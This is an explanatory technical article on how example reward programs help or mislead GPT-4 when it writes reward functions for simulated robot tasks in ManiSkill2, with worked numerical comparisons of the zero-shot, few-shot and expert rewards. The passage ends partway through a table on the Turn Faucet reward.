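# How example reward programs help or mislead a language model that designs rewards: missing terms and shortcut behaviours

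## How does a language model come to write a reward function?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. For example, a robot arm, usually simulated, tries out movements, a reward function scores each moment of the attempt, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the scores. Engineers used to write the reward function for each task by hand. Large language models now do part of this work. A person describes the task in a sentence or two, and the model writes a short program that computes the reward.

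The prompt may also contain an example reward program written for another task. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that such examples helped a language model on some robot tasks and hurt it on others. They traced the difference to small details of the code, such as a missing term or a needlessly strict condition. To judge that explanation, readers need to know what a reward program contains and how a test decides whether the robot has succeeded.

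### Rewards, returns and the success test

At each timestep the controller, which the field calls a policy, receives a description of the scene (joint angles, positions of objects) and puts out an action. The reward program takes the same state and the action and returns a number $r_t$. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

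$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much less a reward counts the later it comes. Text2Reward's experiments with example programs all ran on the simulated benchmark *ManiSkill2* (Gu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), with a low discount factor of 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the learning algorithm. At 0.85, a bonus of 5 that lies twenty steps ahead is worth about 0.19 now (5 × 0.85²⁰), and at 0.95 it is worth about 1.8. Episodes ran for 100 or 200 steps, so a reward that comes only at the end has little influence on what the arm does at the start.

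That is one problem with a sparse reward, which gives 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The other is that an untrained arm moves more or less at random and hardly ever completes the task, so the algorithm has almost no successes to learn from. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025), policies retrained on six ManiSkill2 tasks had an average success rate of 10.1% with sparse rewards and 43.4% with the benchmark's own human-written rewards.

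Those expert rewards are dense, meaning that they give a graded number at every step. The terms that reward progress before the task is complete are called shaping terms. In Lift Cube, for example, an arm must raise a 4 cm cube by 20 cm. The expert reward starts with a reaching term, 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance in metres from the gripper to the cube. It adds 0.25 if the gripper holds the cube, plus a lifting term that increases from 0 to 1 as the cube rises to the goal height. If the cube is high enough and the arm is still, the program returns 2.25 instead of this sum.

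| Situation | Reaching | Grasp | Lifting | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper 20 cm from the cube | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Gripper 5 cm from the cube | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Cube held, still on the table | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Cube held, 10 cm up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Cube held, 20 cm up, arm moving | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Cube 20 cm up, arm still | – | – | – | 2.25 |

In these figures, the centres of the gripper and the cube are assumed to coincide once the gripper holds the cube. Every step towards the goal raises the reward, so the algorithm can improve the policy long before it first succeeds.

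The lifting term is gated, meaning it counts only if the gripper holds the cube. An arm that tips the cube up against its own finger earns nothing for the height, at least until the cube reaches the goal. Gates let a program reward different things at different stages of a task. Xie and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing every if-else statement from the expert rewards, leaving a plain sum of terms. The flattened rewards did about as well on Lift Cube, Pick Cube and Turn Faucet as those the language model wrote without an example, but they failed on the two cabinet tasks and Push Chair. Because the change removed the stage bonuses along with the gates, the result is better evidence about staged rewards as a whole than about any single condition.

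The success test is separate from the reward program. It is the benchmark's yes-or-no check that the task is complete, and researchers use it to measure a policy, typically by the share of attempts that pass. The learning algorithm never has to use it. A reward program can include the same check, as the Lift Cube reward does, but what it rewards may also differ from what the test checks.

Even an expert's reward may give nothing for a condition that the test requires. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.mobile_manipulation.open_cabinet_drawer*, from the benchmark's later version, a drawer passes the test if it is open far enough and has nearly stopped moving. The dense reward gives 2 once the drawer has begun to open, plus up to 2 in proportion to how far it is open. That second part jumps to 3 when the drawer is open far enough, and full success sets the total reward to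 5. A drawer that is open far enough but still sliding therefore earns 2 + 3 = 5, the same as one that has nearly stopped, though only the latter counts as a success. In Lift Cube, similarly, the last two rows of the table have the same reward.

### From an instruction to a trained robot

Before Text2Reward, *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, by Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, used a language model to turn a person's request into a reward for a robot. Xie and colleagues adapted that system's prompt as their baseline for Text2Reward. They describe the older system as building its rewards from hand-designed functions and leaving out the staging. In Text2Reward, the model writes free-form Python, with if-else statements and calls to ordinary numerical libraries.

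The process starts with an instruction. For the cabinet door, the instruction is that a single-arm mobile robot needs to open the door, and that the task is finished when the door's "qpos" is larger than its target. In the simulator, qpos means joint position, which for a door is how far it has swung on its hinge.

The prompt next describes the environment. Xie and colleagues list the quantities the simulator can measure, and their names, in an outline of Python classes with types and short comments. One class describes the robot: the pose of its gripper, its two fingers, its joint speeds, and a function that checks whether it has grasped a given object. Another gives the position and velocity of loose objects such as cubes. A third, for moving parts such as a tap handle, includes the joint's position, speed and target position, along with a function that returns points on the part's surface.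 If a reward program doesn't measure how far such a part has moved, missing data is not the reason, because the outline includes both the joint's position and its target. The outline must have varied somewhat between tasks, because the cabinet programs call a function for the gripper's coordinates that is not in the published sample prompt, which was written for a fixed arm.

The prompt then adds helper functions and some plain advice. The helpers are routines for jobs like combining rotations, which are easy to get wrong from memory. The advice deserves more attention, because every prompt contains it, with or without an example program. It lists the usual parts of a manipulation reward:

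- the distance between the gripper and the target object
- the gap between the object's current state and its goal state
- a penalty on the robot's actions, to keep them moderate
- optional further constraints on the object or the robot

The prompt also recommends writing the reward in stages, as nested if-else statements, because this can make training more stable. It ends with the instruction and a request to think through what the task means before writing a function in a fixed form. Even zero-shot prompting, which includes no example program, therefore gives the model a good deal of guidance. Comparing it with few-shot prompting, which includes an example, measures what a worked example adds to written advice.

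For few-shot prompting, the system picks an example from a pool of instructions, each paired with a reward program known to work. An embedding model turns the new instruction and those in the pool into lists of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. The system then retrieves the example whose instruction is nearest to the new one. Xie and colleagues used one example (k = 1) because the language model could take in only a limited amount of text. The prompt includes the example's instruction and code, with no comment on which parts of the code suit the new task and which belong only to the old one. Because the search compares sentences, it can treat two tasks as close when people describe them in similar words, even if the robot has to move its hand differently.

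To prevent cheating, the system removes the task's own expert reward from the pool. This gives little protection for the cabinet tasks. The door and drawer tasks have the same expert reward program, and their instructions differ only in the words "door" and "drawer", so removing one entry would leave the same program available under the other name. However, the few-shot cabinet programs in the paper's appendix are not copies of the expert program.

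The system then runs the program. If it crashes, the system sends the error message back to the model, which tries again until the code runs. Xie and colleagues examined 100 zero-shot and 100 few-shot programs written without this feedback, and found that 87% of the zero-shot programs and 90% of the few-shot programs ran correctly. The most common mistake was using an attribute from a different class, and a few programs used attributes that did not exist. Feedback brought the error rate close to zero. The check catches only crashes, so a program that runs but leaves out the door's movement still passes.

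Training then begins, using one of two standard algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) collects a batch of fresh attempts, shifts the policy a little towards the actions that turned out well, and collects a new batch. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) stores past attempts and learns from them repeatedly, with a built-in preference for varied behaviour. Neither algorithm has access to the instruction, so each can distinguish good behaviour from bad only by the number the reward program returns. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) points out that training needs no repeated calls to the language model, which keeps the method's computational demands low. The heavy computation is in the simulation. Training one policy on ManiSkill2 took between half an hour and ten hours on a single graphics card.

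After training, a person can watch videos of the robot and send the model comments for revising the reward program. Later systems such as Eureka revise the reward using training statistics instead of human comments. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) places Eureka in the same line of work.

### The ManiSkill2 tasks and their success tests

ManiSkill2 contains twenty families of manipulation tasks, and Text2Reward used seven. The cube and faucet tasks use a fixed arm with a two-fingered gripper. The cabinet tasks use an arm on a mobile base, and the chair task uses a mobile robot with two arms. Starting positions and physical properties such as friction vary between attempts, so a policy cannot rely on memorising one sequence of movements.

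Gu and colleagues give the success tests for six of the seven tasks. They don't list one for Lift Cube, so its entry in the table comes from the check inside the expert reward that Xie and colleagues reprint.

| Task | Success test | What must be still at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Lift Cube | Cube raised by 0.2 m | The robot |
| Pick Cube | Cube within 2.5 cm of a goal point in space | The robot |
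| Stack Cube | Cube A rests stably on cube B, and the gripper has let go | Cube A |
| Turn Faucet | Handle turned past a target angle | Nothing |
| Open Cabinet Door | Door open to at least 90% of its range | The door |
| Open Cabinet Drawer | Drawer open to at least 90% of its range | The drawer |
| Push Chair | Chair within 15 cm of the target and not fallen over | The chair |

The door does have to be still, but how strictly the benchmark enforces this has changed. In the original *ManiSkill* (2021), the door had to stay put for a period of time after opening. *ManiSkill2* requires only that it be static. Later ManiSkill code sets speed limits of 0.1 metres per second and 1 radian per second, which are loose enough for a slowly drifting door to pass. The same file describes success as 90% open but sets the threshold at 75%, so a success rate from the newer version is not directly comparable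 with one from 2023.

The instructions given to the language model do not always match these tests. For the door and drawer tasks, the instruction defines completion by joint position alone. A model that followed it literally would write a reward with no term for stillness, even though the test requires the resulting policy to achieve it. Pick Cube and Push Chair have the same gap. The Turn Faucet instruction matches its test, and the Stack Cube instruction explicitly states that the cube must be static and free of the gripper.

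None of the seven tests requires a grasp at the end, and Stack Cube forbids one. The original *ManiSkill* explicitly places no constraint on how the robot opens a cabinet door, and gives pulling the door by its side as an acceptable alternative to using the handle. In the later version, ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* computes whether the gripper holds the cube, but determines success without using that result. A programmer who makes the reward depend on a grasp is therefore adding a condition that the benchmark doesn't test. That may be sensible, since a firm grip is often the easiest way to move something.

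### The results of 2023

The published results came from gpt-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Newer models have long since replaced it, so the figures are best read as a record of how an older model performed.

Xie and colleagues compared generated and expert rewards on 17 manipulation tasks. These were the seven from ManiSkill2 and ten from MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark with simpler tasks such as pressing a button or closing a window. On 13 of the 17, the generated rewards led to success rates and learning speeds similar to or better than those of the expert rewards. On four tasks, the generated rewards did better. For example, policies trained with them learned Open Cabinet Door faster and reached a higher success rate on Pick Cube.

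If anything, the comparison favoured the experts, because Xie and colleagues tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the expert reward and then kept them fixed. However, they judged the results "comparable" by reading learning curves averaged over five training runs, which is a looser standard than measuring the difference. The retraining in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* also supports their conclusion, with an average success rate of 55.4% for Text2Reward's programs and 43.4% for the experts' on six ManiSkill2 tasks. But its success tests were in some respects more lenient than the benchmark's (a cube within 5 cm of the goal, a chair within 30 cm), and its version of Text2Reward went through several rounds of revision, so the figure cannot substitute for the original one-shot result.

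Most of the headline result also has little to do with example programs, because the study used few-shot prompting only on ManiSkill2. The code that Xie and colleagues released has scripts for zero-shot and few-shot runs on ManiSkill2, but only zero-shot scripts for MetaWorld. The ten MetaWorld tasks therefore show what the model could do with a description and some advice. The study's evidence about the effect of an example, which is helpful on some tasks and harmful on others, has to come from the handful of ManiSkill2 tasks.

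## When do example reward programs help?

Xie and colleagues plotted policies' success rates during training for six of the seven ManiSkill2 tasks, leaving Stack Cube for a separate experiment with human feedback. On two tasks that they call not fully solvable, policies trained with few-shot rewards did markedly better than those trained with zero-shot rewards. They don't name the two tasks. One is almost certainly Push Chair, since they show the zero-shot policy failing at it and report that the few-shot policy solves it reliably. The other is probably Open Cabinet Drawer, because zero-shot rewards did better on Turn Faucet and Open Cabinet Door, and they class Lift Cube and Pick Cube as fairly easy.

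They also report an advantage for few-shot on Lift Cube and Pick Cube. The size of the advantage is hard to judge because the paper has curves but no table of final success rates for these tasks.

Xie and colleagues think the few-shot and zero-shot results differ on Lift Cube, Pick Cube and Push Chair because the few-shot program uses conditions to separate the stages of the task, while the zero-shot program adds up the terms for all the stages at every step. GPT-4 reliably followed the prompt's written advice to use stages only when it also had a program to imitate. They thought that later models might not need an example.

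### The Lift Cube programs in numbers

The two printed programs for Lift Cube are short enough to work through. Let $d$ be the distance in metres from the gripper to the cube, $z$ the height of the cube's centre above the table, and $g$ equal to 1 if the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise. Apart from a small penalty on large actions, the zero-shot program returns

$$r = -0.4\,d + 0.2\,g - 0.4\,|z - 0.2|$$

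and adds $0.1\,(z - 0.2)$ once the centre is above 0.2 m. The few-shot program returns

$$r = \bigl(1 - \tanh(5d)\bigr) + g\,\bigl(2 - \tanh(5\,|0.2 - h|)\bigr)$$

where $h = z - 0.02$ is how far the cube has risen, since its centre starts 2 cm above the table. If the cube has risen 20 cm and the arm is still, the program returns 5 instead.

| Situation | Zero-shot reward | Few-shot reward |
|---|---|---|
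| Gripper 20 cm from the cube | −0.152 | 0.24 |
| Gripper 5 cm from the cube | −0.092 | 0.76 |
| Cube held, still on the table | 0.128 | 2.24 |
| Cube held, 10 cm up | 0.168 | 2.54 |
| Cube held, 18 cm up | 0.200 | 2.90 |
| Cube held, 20 cm up, arm moving | 0.194 | 3.00 |
| Cube held, 20 cm up, arm still | 0.194 | 5.00 |

With a weight of 0.4, a lift of 0.2 m should add 0.08 to the zero-shot reward. It adds slightly less, because the program compares the height of the cube's centre with the goal height and ignores that the centre starts at 2 cm. The reward therefore peaks when the cube has risen 18 cm, with a gain of 0.072, and then falls slightly. A policy that maximised it exactly would stop 2 cm short of the height needed for success. Going higher loses very little reward, so an imprecise arm might still pass the test, but the reward does not favour doing so. In the few-shot program, the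 same lift adds 0.76, the reward peaks at the correct height, and keeping the arm still at the top adds another 2.

The proportions matter more than the absolute sizes, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The zero-shot reward gives an arm little more to learn from once it has learned to grasp. It rises by 0.346 between the first and last rows of the table, but only 19% of that rise comes after the gripper has taken hold of the cube, compared with 58% for the few-shot reward. The zero-shot penalty on actions, which can reach 0.026 per step, is also large enough to compete with the gain from lifting.

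Finishing properly also earns more reward in the few-shot program. It gives 5 at every step from then on, which is worth about 33 (5 / 0.15) at a discount factor of 0.85, while holding the cube up as the arm keeps moving is worth 20. The expert's own Lift Cube reward doesn't distinguish between the two. The bonus of 5 and the grasp reward of 1 are the same as in the expert's Pick Cube program, which suggests that GPT-4 took them from there.

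A prompt can get a success bonus into a generated program by showing an example or by supplying the bonus directly. *Text2Touch* (2025) used language models to write rewards for a robot hand that rotates objects by touch. The prompt supplied a success bonus and a penalty for dropping the object, and the model could scale both. Without them, none of the generated rewards led to success.

A success bonus does not always explain the improvement. In Pick Cube, the few-shot program returns 2.25 on success, which is no more than its other terms already total when the gripper holds the cube at the goal. It still did better than the zero-shot program, and better than the expert reward, which has a large bonus. The few-shot programs for both tasks give a larger reward for the later part of the job. In the zero-shot Pick Cube program, grasping the cube adds 0.4 to the reward and carrying it the last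 20 cm to the goal adds 0.1. In the few-shot program, grasping adds 0.25 and switches on a placement term worth 0.24 at 20 cm from the goal, and carrying the cube the rest of the way adds 0.76.

The few-shot programs differ from the zero-shot ones in both their conditions and their proportions, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these two differences. The flattened expert rewards, which kept the expert's terms but had no if-else statements, provide some evidence. They did only about as well as the zero-shot programs on Lift Cube and Pick Cube, so if few-shot really was better on those tasks, good shaping terms alone don't explain it.

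### Tasks in which the reward has to change direction

The expert's code suggests why the flattened rewards failed on Push Chair and the two cabinet tasks but not on the simpler ones. In Lift Cube, a cube that is higher and closer to the gripper is better at every stage. The terms for reaching, grasping and lifting therefore never conflict, and their sum still rewards progress on the task.

Push Chair is different, because the robot has to set the chair moving and later stop it. While the chair is more than 15 cm from its target, the expert reward includes a term for speed towards the target, which adds about 0.79 at 0.5 metres per second. Within 15 cm, the reward replaces that term with one that adds 2 for a motionless chair and only 0.01 for a chair moving at 0.5 metres per second. A fixed weight on speed can't reward both movement far from the target and stillness near it.

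The zero-shot Push Chair program has terms for the distance from the hands to the chair, the distance from the chair to the target, the chair's speed towards the target, its tilt and the size of the robot's actions. None rewards bringing the chair to rest, although the chair must be still to pass the success test. The few-shot program has a bonus for bringing the chair near the target, a term that grows as the chair slows down, and a further bonus once it has almost stopped. Its distance thresholds are twice the expert's (20 cm instead of 10 cm from hands to chair, and 30 cm instead of 15 cm from chair to target). Evidently, a policy could learn the task from a reward with the right structure even when its thresholds were loose.

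The expert reward for the cabinets also switches from rewarding opening speed to penalising movement once the door or drawer is open far enough. If both terms were always added together, a drawer sliding at 0.5 metres per second would gain 1.25 from the speed term, compared with a drawer at rest, and lose only 0.5 to the penalty, so the sum would favour motion even when the drawer should stop.

Terms written for separate stages may stop working when someone adds them together, but a program written as a sum from the start can sometimes work. Xie and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the failures, that harder tasks need staged rewards, which their results don't quite support. The zero-shot program for Open Cabinet Door is also a sum, with a single condition that adds a bonus when the door is still. Policies trained on it opened the door, and it did better on that task than the few-shot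 program, which has stages. An example with stages should help most where the robot must first do something and then stop doing it, as with the chair.

### Programs that run and programs that work

Examples might also help by showing the model the correct names of variables and functions. The table breaks down the errors that Xie and colleagues found in their 200 test programs, which covered ten ManiSkill2 tasks.

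| Outcome | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an attribute that belongs to another class | 6% | 4% |
| Uses an attribute that does not exist | 3% | 2% |
| Syntax error or mismatched array shapes | 3% | 3% |
| Imports the wrong package function | 1% | 1% |
| Runs correctly | 87% | 90% |

The table gives little reason to think that examples make the code more reliable. With 100 programs of each kind, a difference of three percentage points could easily be due to chance (its standard error is about 4.5 points). The difference comes entirely from attribute names, where one would expect an example to help.

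The error rate also depends heavily on the set-up. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) reran zero-shot Text2Reward with a later version of GPT-4 on twelve tasks, six from ManiSkill2 and six from MetaWorld. On average, 48% of the programs failed to run, compared with 13% in the original study. Many used undefined variables or didn't follow the required template. They had changed the prompts, and their system needs a program to return the value of each reward term as well as the total, which may explain part of the increase.

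Code that runs can still omit a term, and finding the omission takes someone who knows what the task requires. Sun and colleagues give an example from the MetaWorld task Door Unlock, in which a robot must rotate a lock counter-clockwise. The model's first program has a variable called "rotation_reward", but its value is always zero. According to a comment in the code, the rotation reward is not implemented because no rotation action has been defined. The working terms reward the robot for bringing the gripper to the lock, closing it there and keeping its actions small. A robot that rests its closed gripper against the lock without turning the lock gets the highest possible reward, 0.5 per step. This program passed the execution test and went on to training.

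### Examples that show the goal

Text2Reward's example program comes from another task, so it can show what a good reward looks like but contains no information about the new goal. Other researchers have put examples of the goal itself into the prompt.

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used no reward program. After each attempt, GPT-3 received a description of the task, a few examples from the user and a text account of what the agent had just done, and was asked whether this met the user's objective. Its yes or no became a reward of 1 or 0. One test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. The agent had to learn when a particular user would refuse, for instance whenever the offer was below 30% of the money.

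With ten examples and no explanations, GPT-3 was about as accurate as a small model trained on the same ten examples. With a single example and a short explanation, GPT-3 remained accurate, while the small model, which could not take text as input, got worse. When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation, the accuracy of GPT-3's rewards dropped by 32% on average and that of the trained agents by 29%.

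In a longer negotiation game, the users' objectives were styles such as "stubborn" or "versatile", and the prompt contained three explained examples. GPT-3 gave the right reward 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained on the same examples. Agents trained with GPT-3's rewards showed the intended style 80% of the time, close to the 84% reached with the true reward. Ten people then chose their own styles and labelled three negotiations each. On average, they rated the agents trained on their labels 3.7 out of 5. Agents trained with the yes and no labels swapped scored 1.6, so wrong examples also steered the training.

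The result on explanations matters for Text2Reward because its example programs don't include explanations. Xie and colleagues did not test an annotated example. It might well help, though a yes-or-no judgement about an offer of money is much simpler to produce than a reward program for a robot. Kwon and colleagues also found that GPT-3 could often do without examples when the objective was a familiar concept, such as an equal outcome for both players. Most ManiSkill2 goals are just as easy to put into words ("lift it up by 0.2 meters"), but GPT-4 in 2023 lacked a good way of turning them into rewards.

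*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of example, the model's own earlier programs for the same task. GPT-4 writes six reward programs, and the system trains a policy with each. A person watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst. The next prompt contains the programs used to train those two policies, with the values that each reward term took during training, and GPT-4 writes six more. Five rounds take 49 comparisons between videos. The preprint of the study (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) includes the full prompt, which labels the two programs as good and bad examples and includes an instruction to modify the good one. Text2Reward's prompt has no such labels or training records.

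In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues used the task's own score in place of the person's choices, although GPT-4 never saw that score. To test whether GPT-4 was just recalling rewards from its training data, they also had it write the same number of programs, 30, with no feedback. The table gives results for six of the nine simulated tasks. Higher scores are better, and Quadcopter scores are negative because they measure the distance from a target.

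| Task | No feedback | Good program only | Full prompt, automatic choices | Full prompt, human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.014 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant (run fast) | 9.35 | 11.97 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid (run fast) | 8.31 | 8.21 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| ShadowHand (turn an object) | 9.48 | 13.66 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| AllegroHand (turn an object) | 23.88 | 25.39 | 25.03 | 24.13 |
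| FrankaCabinet (open a door) | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | – |

With automatic choices, the full prompt improved on the no-feedback score by 29% on Ant and 40% on ShadowHand, so recall can't be the whole explanation, though it probably explains a good deal. On ShadowHand, the older methods that learn a reward from human comparisons alone never scored above 0.32, even with 15,000 comparisons, while GPT-4 scored 9.48 without any. On FrankaCabinet, GPT-4 reached the maximum score without feedback or examples, so examples could not have improved it.

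The second column of scores comes from prompts that contained only the good program and its training record. On Ant and ShadowHand, these prompts did about as well as the full prompt, so a successful program for the same task seems to be the most useful part of the feedback on those two tasks. The FrankaCabinet score fell to 0.51, but each score in the table is the best of five repeats of the whole procedure, and the repeats varied a lot. On Ant and ShadowHand, the standard deviations for the full prompt and for no feedback were between 1.7 and 2.4.

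With human choices, the average gain over no feedback was about 18% across five tasks. Most of that gain came from Quadcopter, where scores varied between repeats by far more than they improved. Without Quadcopter, the average gain was about 9%. The human trials also used a newer model, GPT-4o, while the no-feedback scores came from GPT-4, so the human choices may not account for the whole gain.

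Yu and colleagues also tried a task for which no standard reward exists, making a simulated humanoid jump like a person. Many early policies lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which got the body off the ground but didn't look like a human jump. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a policy that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. After further rounds, the humanoid bent both legs, lowered its upper body and jumped. When 20 other volunteers compared a video of this jump with the best one produced without feedback, 17 preferred the jump produced with feedback.

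## What does the model copy from an example?

The example programs in Text2Reward's prompts come from other tasks, so a detail that GPT-4 copies may suit the old task but not the new one. Xie and colleagues don't say in the paper which example the system retrieved for each task. Their code's README lists the scripts that generate few-shot programs, but not the examples they retrieve. The only way to identify the likely examples is to compare the generated programs with the expert rewards, which the paper prints for six tasks.

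The zero-shot programs help identify what the model copied. If a few-shot program shares a detail with another task's expert reward and the zero-shot program lacks it, the detail probably came from the example. If the zero-shot program has it too, the match is weak evidence of copying.

### Matching the programs to their likely examples

| Generated program | Likely example | Details in common |
|---|---|---|
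| Lift Cube | Expert Pick Cube | Bonuses of 5 for success and 1 for a grasp, variable names |
| Turn Faucet | Expert Pick Cube | The same bonuses, a condition that the robot be still |
| Stack Cube (first version) | Expert Pick Cube | The same bonuses, a 2.5 cm threshold, variable names |
| Pick Cube | Expert Lift Cube | 2.25 for success, 0.25 for a grasp |
| Open Cabinet Door | Expert Push Chair | A logarithm of distance, a tiny action penalty, an offset of −10 |
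| Open Cabinet Drawer | Expert Push Chair | The same three, and a bonus of 2 for being within 10 cm |
| Push Chair | Expert reward for moving a bucket | Two quantities that the program computes but never uses |

Lift Cube is the closest match. The printed expert program for Pick Cube has 17 lines, not counting the import and the function's opening line. Twelve of them reappear word for word, in the same order, in the few-shot Lift Cube program. The other five differ only where the tasks do. The goal is now a height instead of a point in space, and "place_reward" has become "lift_reward". The grasp gate is the same. GPT-4 also added a 2 cm correction for the height of the cube's centre, which the Pick Cube reward doesn't need.

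The few-shot Pick Cube program, in turn, follows the expert reward for Lift Cube, so the two tasks seem to have served as examples for each other. GPT-4 probably did not just reproduce the benchmark's code from its training data, since each program would then resemble the expert reward for its own task.

With Turn Faucet, GPT-4 applied the Pick Cube reward to a very different object. The program has the same bonuses and the same gate, so turning the handle earns nothing unless the gripper holds it. It gives the success bonus only if the robot is still, a condition that makes sense for Pick Cube but is missing from the tap's instruction, success test and expert reward. Two further changes are easy to overlook:

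- The function that checks for a grasp takes an angle, presumably a tolerance for how cleanly the fingers must grip. The zero-shot program leaves it at the default, which is 85 degrees in the published prompt. The few-shot program sets it to 30, as the Pick Cube reward does.
- The few-shot program measures the gripper's distance to a single point on the handle. That works for a small cube, but a tap handle may be long or curved. The zero-shot program measures the distance to the nearest point on the handle's surface.

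The two cabinet programs share an unusual term with the expert Push Chair reward. If $d$ is the distance in metres from the gripper to the object, the term is

$$-d - \ln(d + 0.00001)$$

with the logarithm limited to the range from −10 to 0. The term is worth 2.2 at 10 cm, 4.6 at 1 cm and 10 on contact. The offset of −10 in these programs cancels that maximum. In the door program, this reward for closeness competes with the reward for opening the door. Both programs also multiply the size of the robot's action by 0.000001 to get a penalty, and both contain the chair program's comment "Assume action is relative and normalized" word for word.

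The cabinets share an expert reward that has no logarithm, no action penalty and an offset of −7. Neither few-shot program resembles it, so the system probably removed it from the pool under both its names.

GPT-4 also made a mistake when it adapted the chair code for the drawer. The chair program takes four points on the grippers, finds the nearest point of the chair to each, and averages the four distances. The drawer program takes the minimum along the other axis of the distance table, so it finds the nearest gripper point to every point of the handle and averages those distances. If the gripper holds a 40 cm handle in the middle, the average point on the handle is still about 10 cm away. The closeness term then stays near 2.2 instead of approaching 10, and the robot may not get the bonus for being close even though it is holding the handle.

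### How certain are the matches?

Some of the overlap is just the benchmark's usual style. ManiSkill's later *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.two_robot_pick_cube* uses the name "tcp_to_obj_dist" and the formula 1 − tanh(5 × distance), both of which are also in the Pick Cube reward. So an expert reward that the paper doesn't print, such as the one for Stack Cube, might match the Lift Cube and Turn Faucet programs equally well.

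Programs can also resemble each other when there is no example to copy. The zero-shot Lift Cube program sets the grasp angle to 30 degrees, as the experts do. The zero-shot Push Chair program computes the chair's tilt with the same two lines of code as the expert reward. The zero-shot programs for the door and drawer are identical apart from their import statements, and the door program has comments about a drawer. GPT-4 may have got these details from parts of the prompt that the paper doesn't print, or from its training data.

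A detail is stronger evidence of copying if it has no purpose in the new program, because the task gives no reason to include it. The stillness condition for the tap is one example, and Push Chair has two more.

### Leftovers from a bucket

The few-shot Push Chair program calculates the midpoint of each gripper ("ee_mids") and the logarithm of the chair's tilt, but uses neither. The expert reward for Push Chair doesn't calculate them.

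Both would be useful in another task from the original benchmark. *ManiSkill* describes a task in which a two-armed robot lifts a bucket of balls onto a platform. Its designers found the lift very hard for an agent to learn, so they added a term based on the angle between the lines from the two grippers to the bucket's centre of mass, which encourages the robot to put its grippers on opposite sides of the bucket. Another term penalises a difference in height between the grippers. A program would naturally calculate each gripper's position for these terms. The designers also penalised the logarithm of the tilt, because a bucket is harder to keep upright than a chair. None of the benchmark's other three rewards has these terms.

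The few-shot program also starts from an offset of −20 and calls the chair "actor", which none of the printed expert rewards do. These details suggest a source outside the paper's appendix. The bucket reward is still the best candidate for that source, but *ManiSkill* describes it in words, without offsets or variable names, so its description can't be used to check either detail. The study's error analysis covered ten ManiSkill2 tasks, three more than Xie and colleagues used for training, so the pool may well have included tasks that the paper doesn't show.

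If the match is right, GPT-4 did more here than change names. It left out the lifting stage and the terms for holding the bucket from both sides. It kept the steps the two tasks share, which are reaching the object, keeping it upright, moving it to a target and bringing it to rest.

### Quality and relevance

Xie and colleagues attribute the cases in which few-shot prompting did worse to the "quality and relevance" of the examples. They don't define either term, but the printed programs suggest a way to define them.

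An example is high quality if it is complete and well scaled for its own task. It is complete if it measures everything the task's success test requires. It is well scaled if the reward rises noticeably as the robot makes progress and each stage gives more reward than the one before. *ManiSkill* follows this rule about stages so that an agent has no reason to stay in an intermediate stage forever.

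The expert Pick Cube reward meets this standard because a robot can earn at most 3 per step before it succeeds and earns 5 afterwards. The expert Lift Cube reward falls slightly short, because success earns no more than the step before it. The few-shot Pick Cube program has the same weakness, which GPT-4 seems to have copied along with the structure.

An example is relevant if the new task needs the same contacts, stages and units. Even an excellent reward can fail this test, as the Pick Cube reward does when the new task is turning a tap.

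| New task and likely example | Contacts | Stages | Units of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift Cube from Pick Cube | Same | Same | Same |
| Stack Cube from Pick Cube | Same | Ends by letting go | Same |
| Turn Faucet from Pick Cube | A push can be enough | No need to stop | Radians instead of metres |
| Door from Push Chair | Pulling instead of pushing | Same | Radians instead of metres |
| Drawer from Push Chair | Pulling instead of pushing | Same | Same |
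| Push Chair from the bucket | Pushing instead of holding | No lifting | Same |

Stack Cube shows what can happen when a task differs from the example only in its last stage. The paper doesn't say whether its initial program for this task is zero-shot or few-shot, but the program follows the Pick Cube reward so closely that the model was almost certainly given an example. A robot that holds cube A in place on top of cube B gets about 3 per step: 1 for reaching, 1 for the grasp and 1 for the placement. Success gives 5, but requires the robot to let go. Once the gripper opens, the grasp and placement terms disappear. If the cube isn't in place and motionless at that moment, the reward falls to 1 or less.

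The policy trained with this program put cube A on cube B but didn't release it. The program gives more reward for releasing the cube cleanly than for holding on to it. But a clumsy release loses a lot of reward, and a policy has to try clumsy releases while it is learning. The same terms do no harm in Pick Cube, because there the robot can keep holding the cube.

### The wrong units for a tap

Differences in units are harder to spot, because the code looks the same. In the Pick Cube reward, the progress term is 1 − tanh(5x), where x is the cube's distance from the goal in metres. The few-shot Turn Faucet program uses the same formula, but x is the angle left to turn, in radians. One metre is a long way for a cube on a table, but one radian (57 degrees) is an ordinary turn of a handle.

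| Angle left to turn | Few-shot turning term | Zero-shot turning term | Expert turning term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 radians | 0.0000006 | −1.05 | 0.01 |
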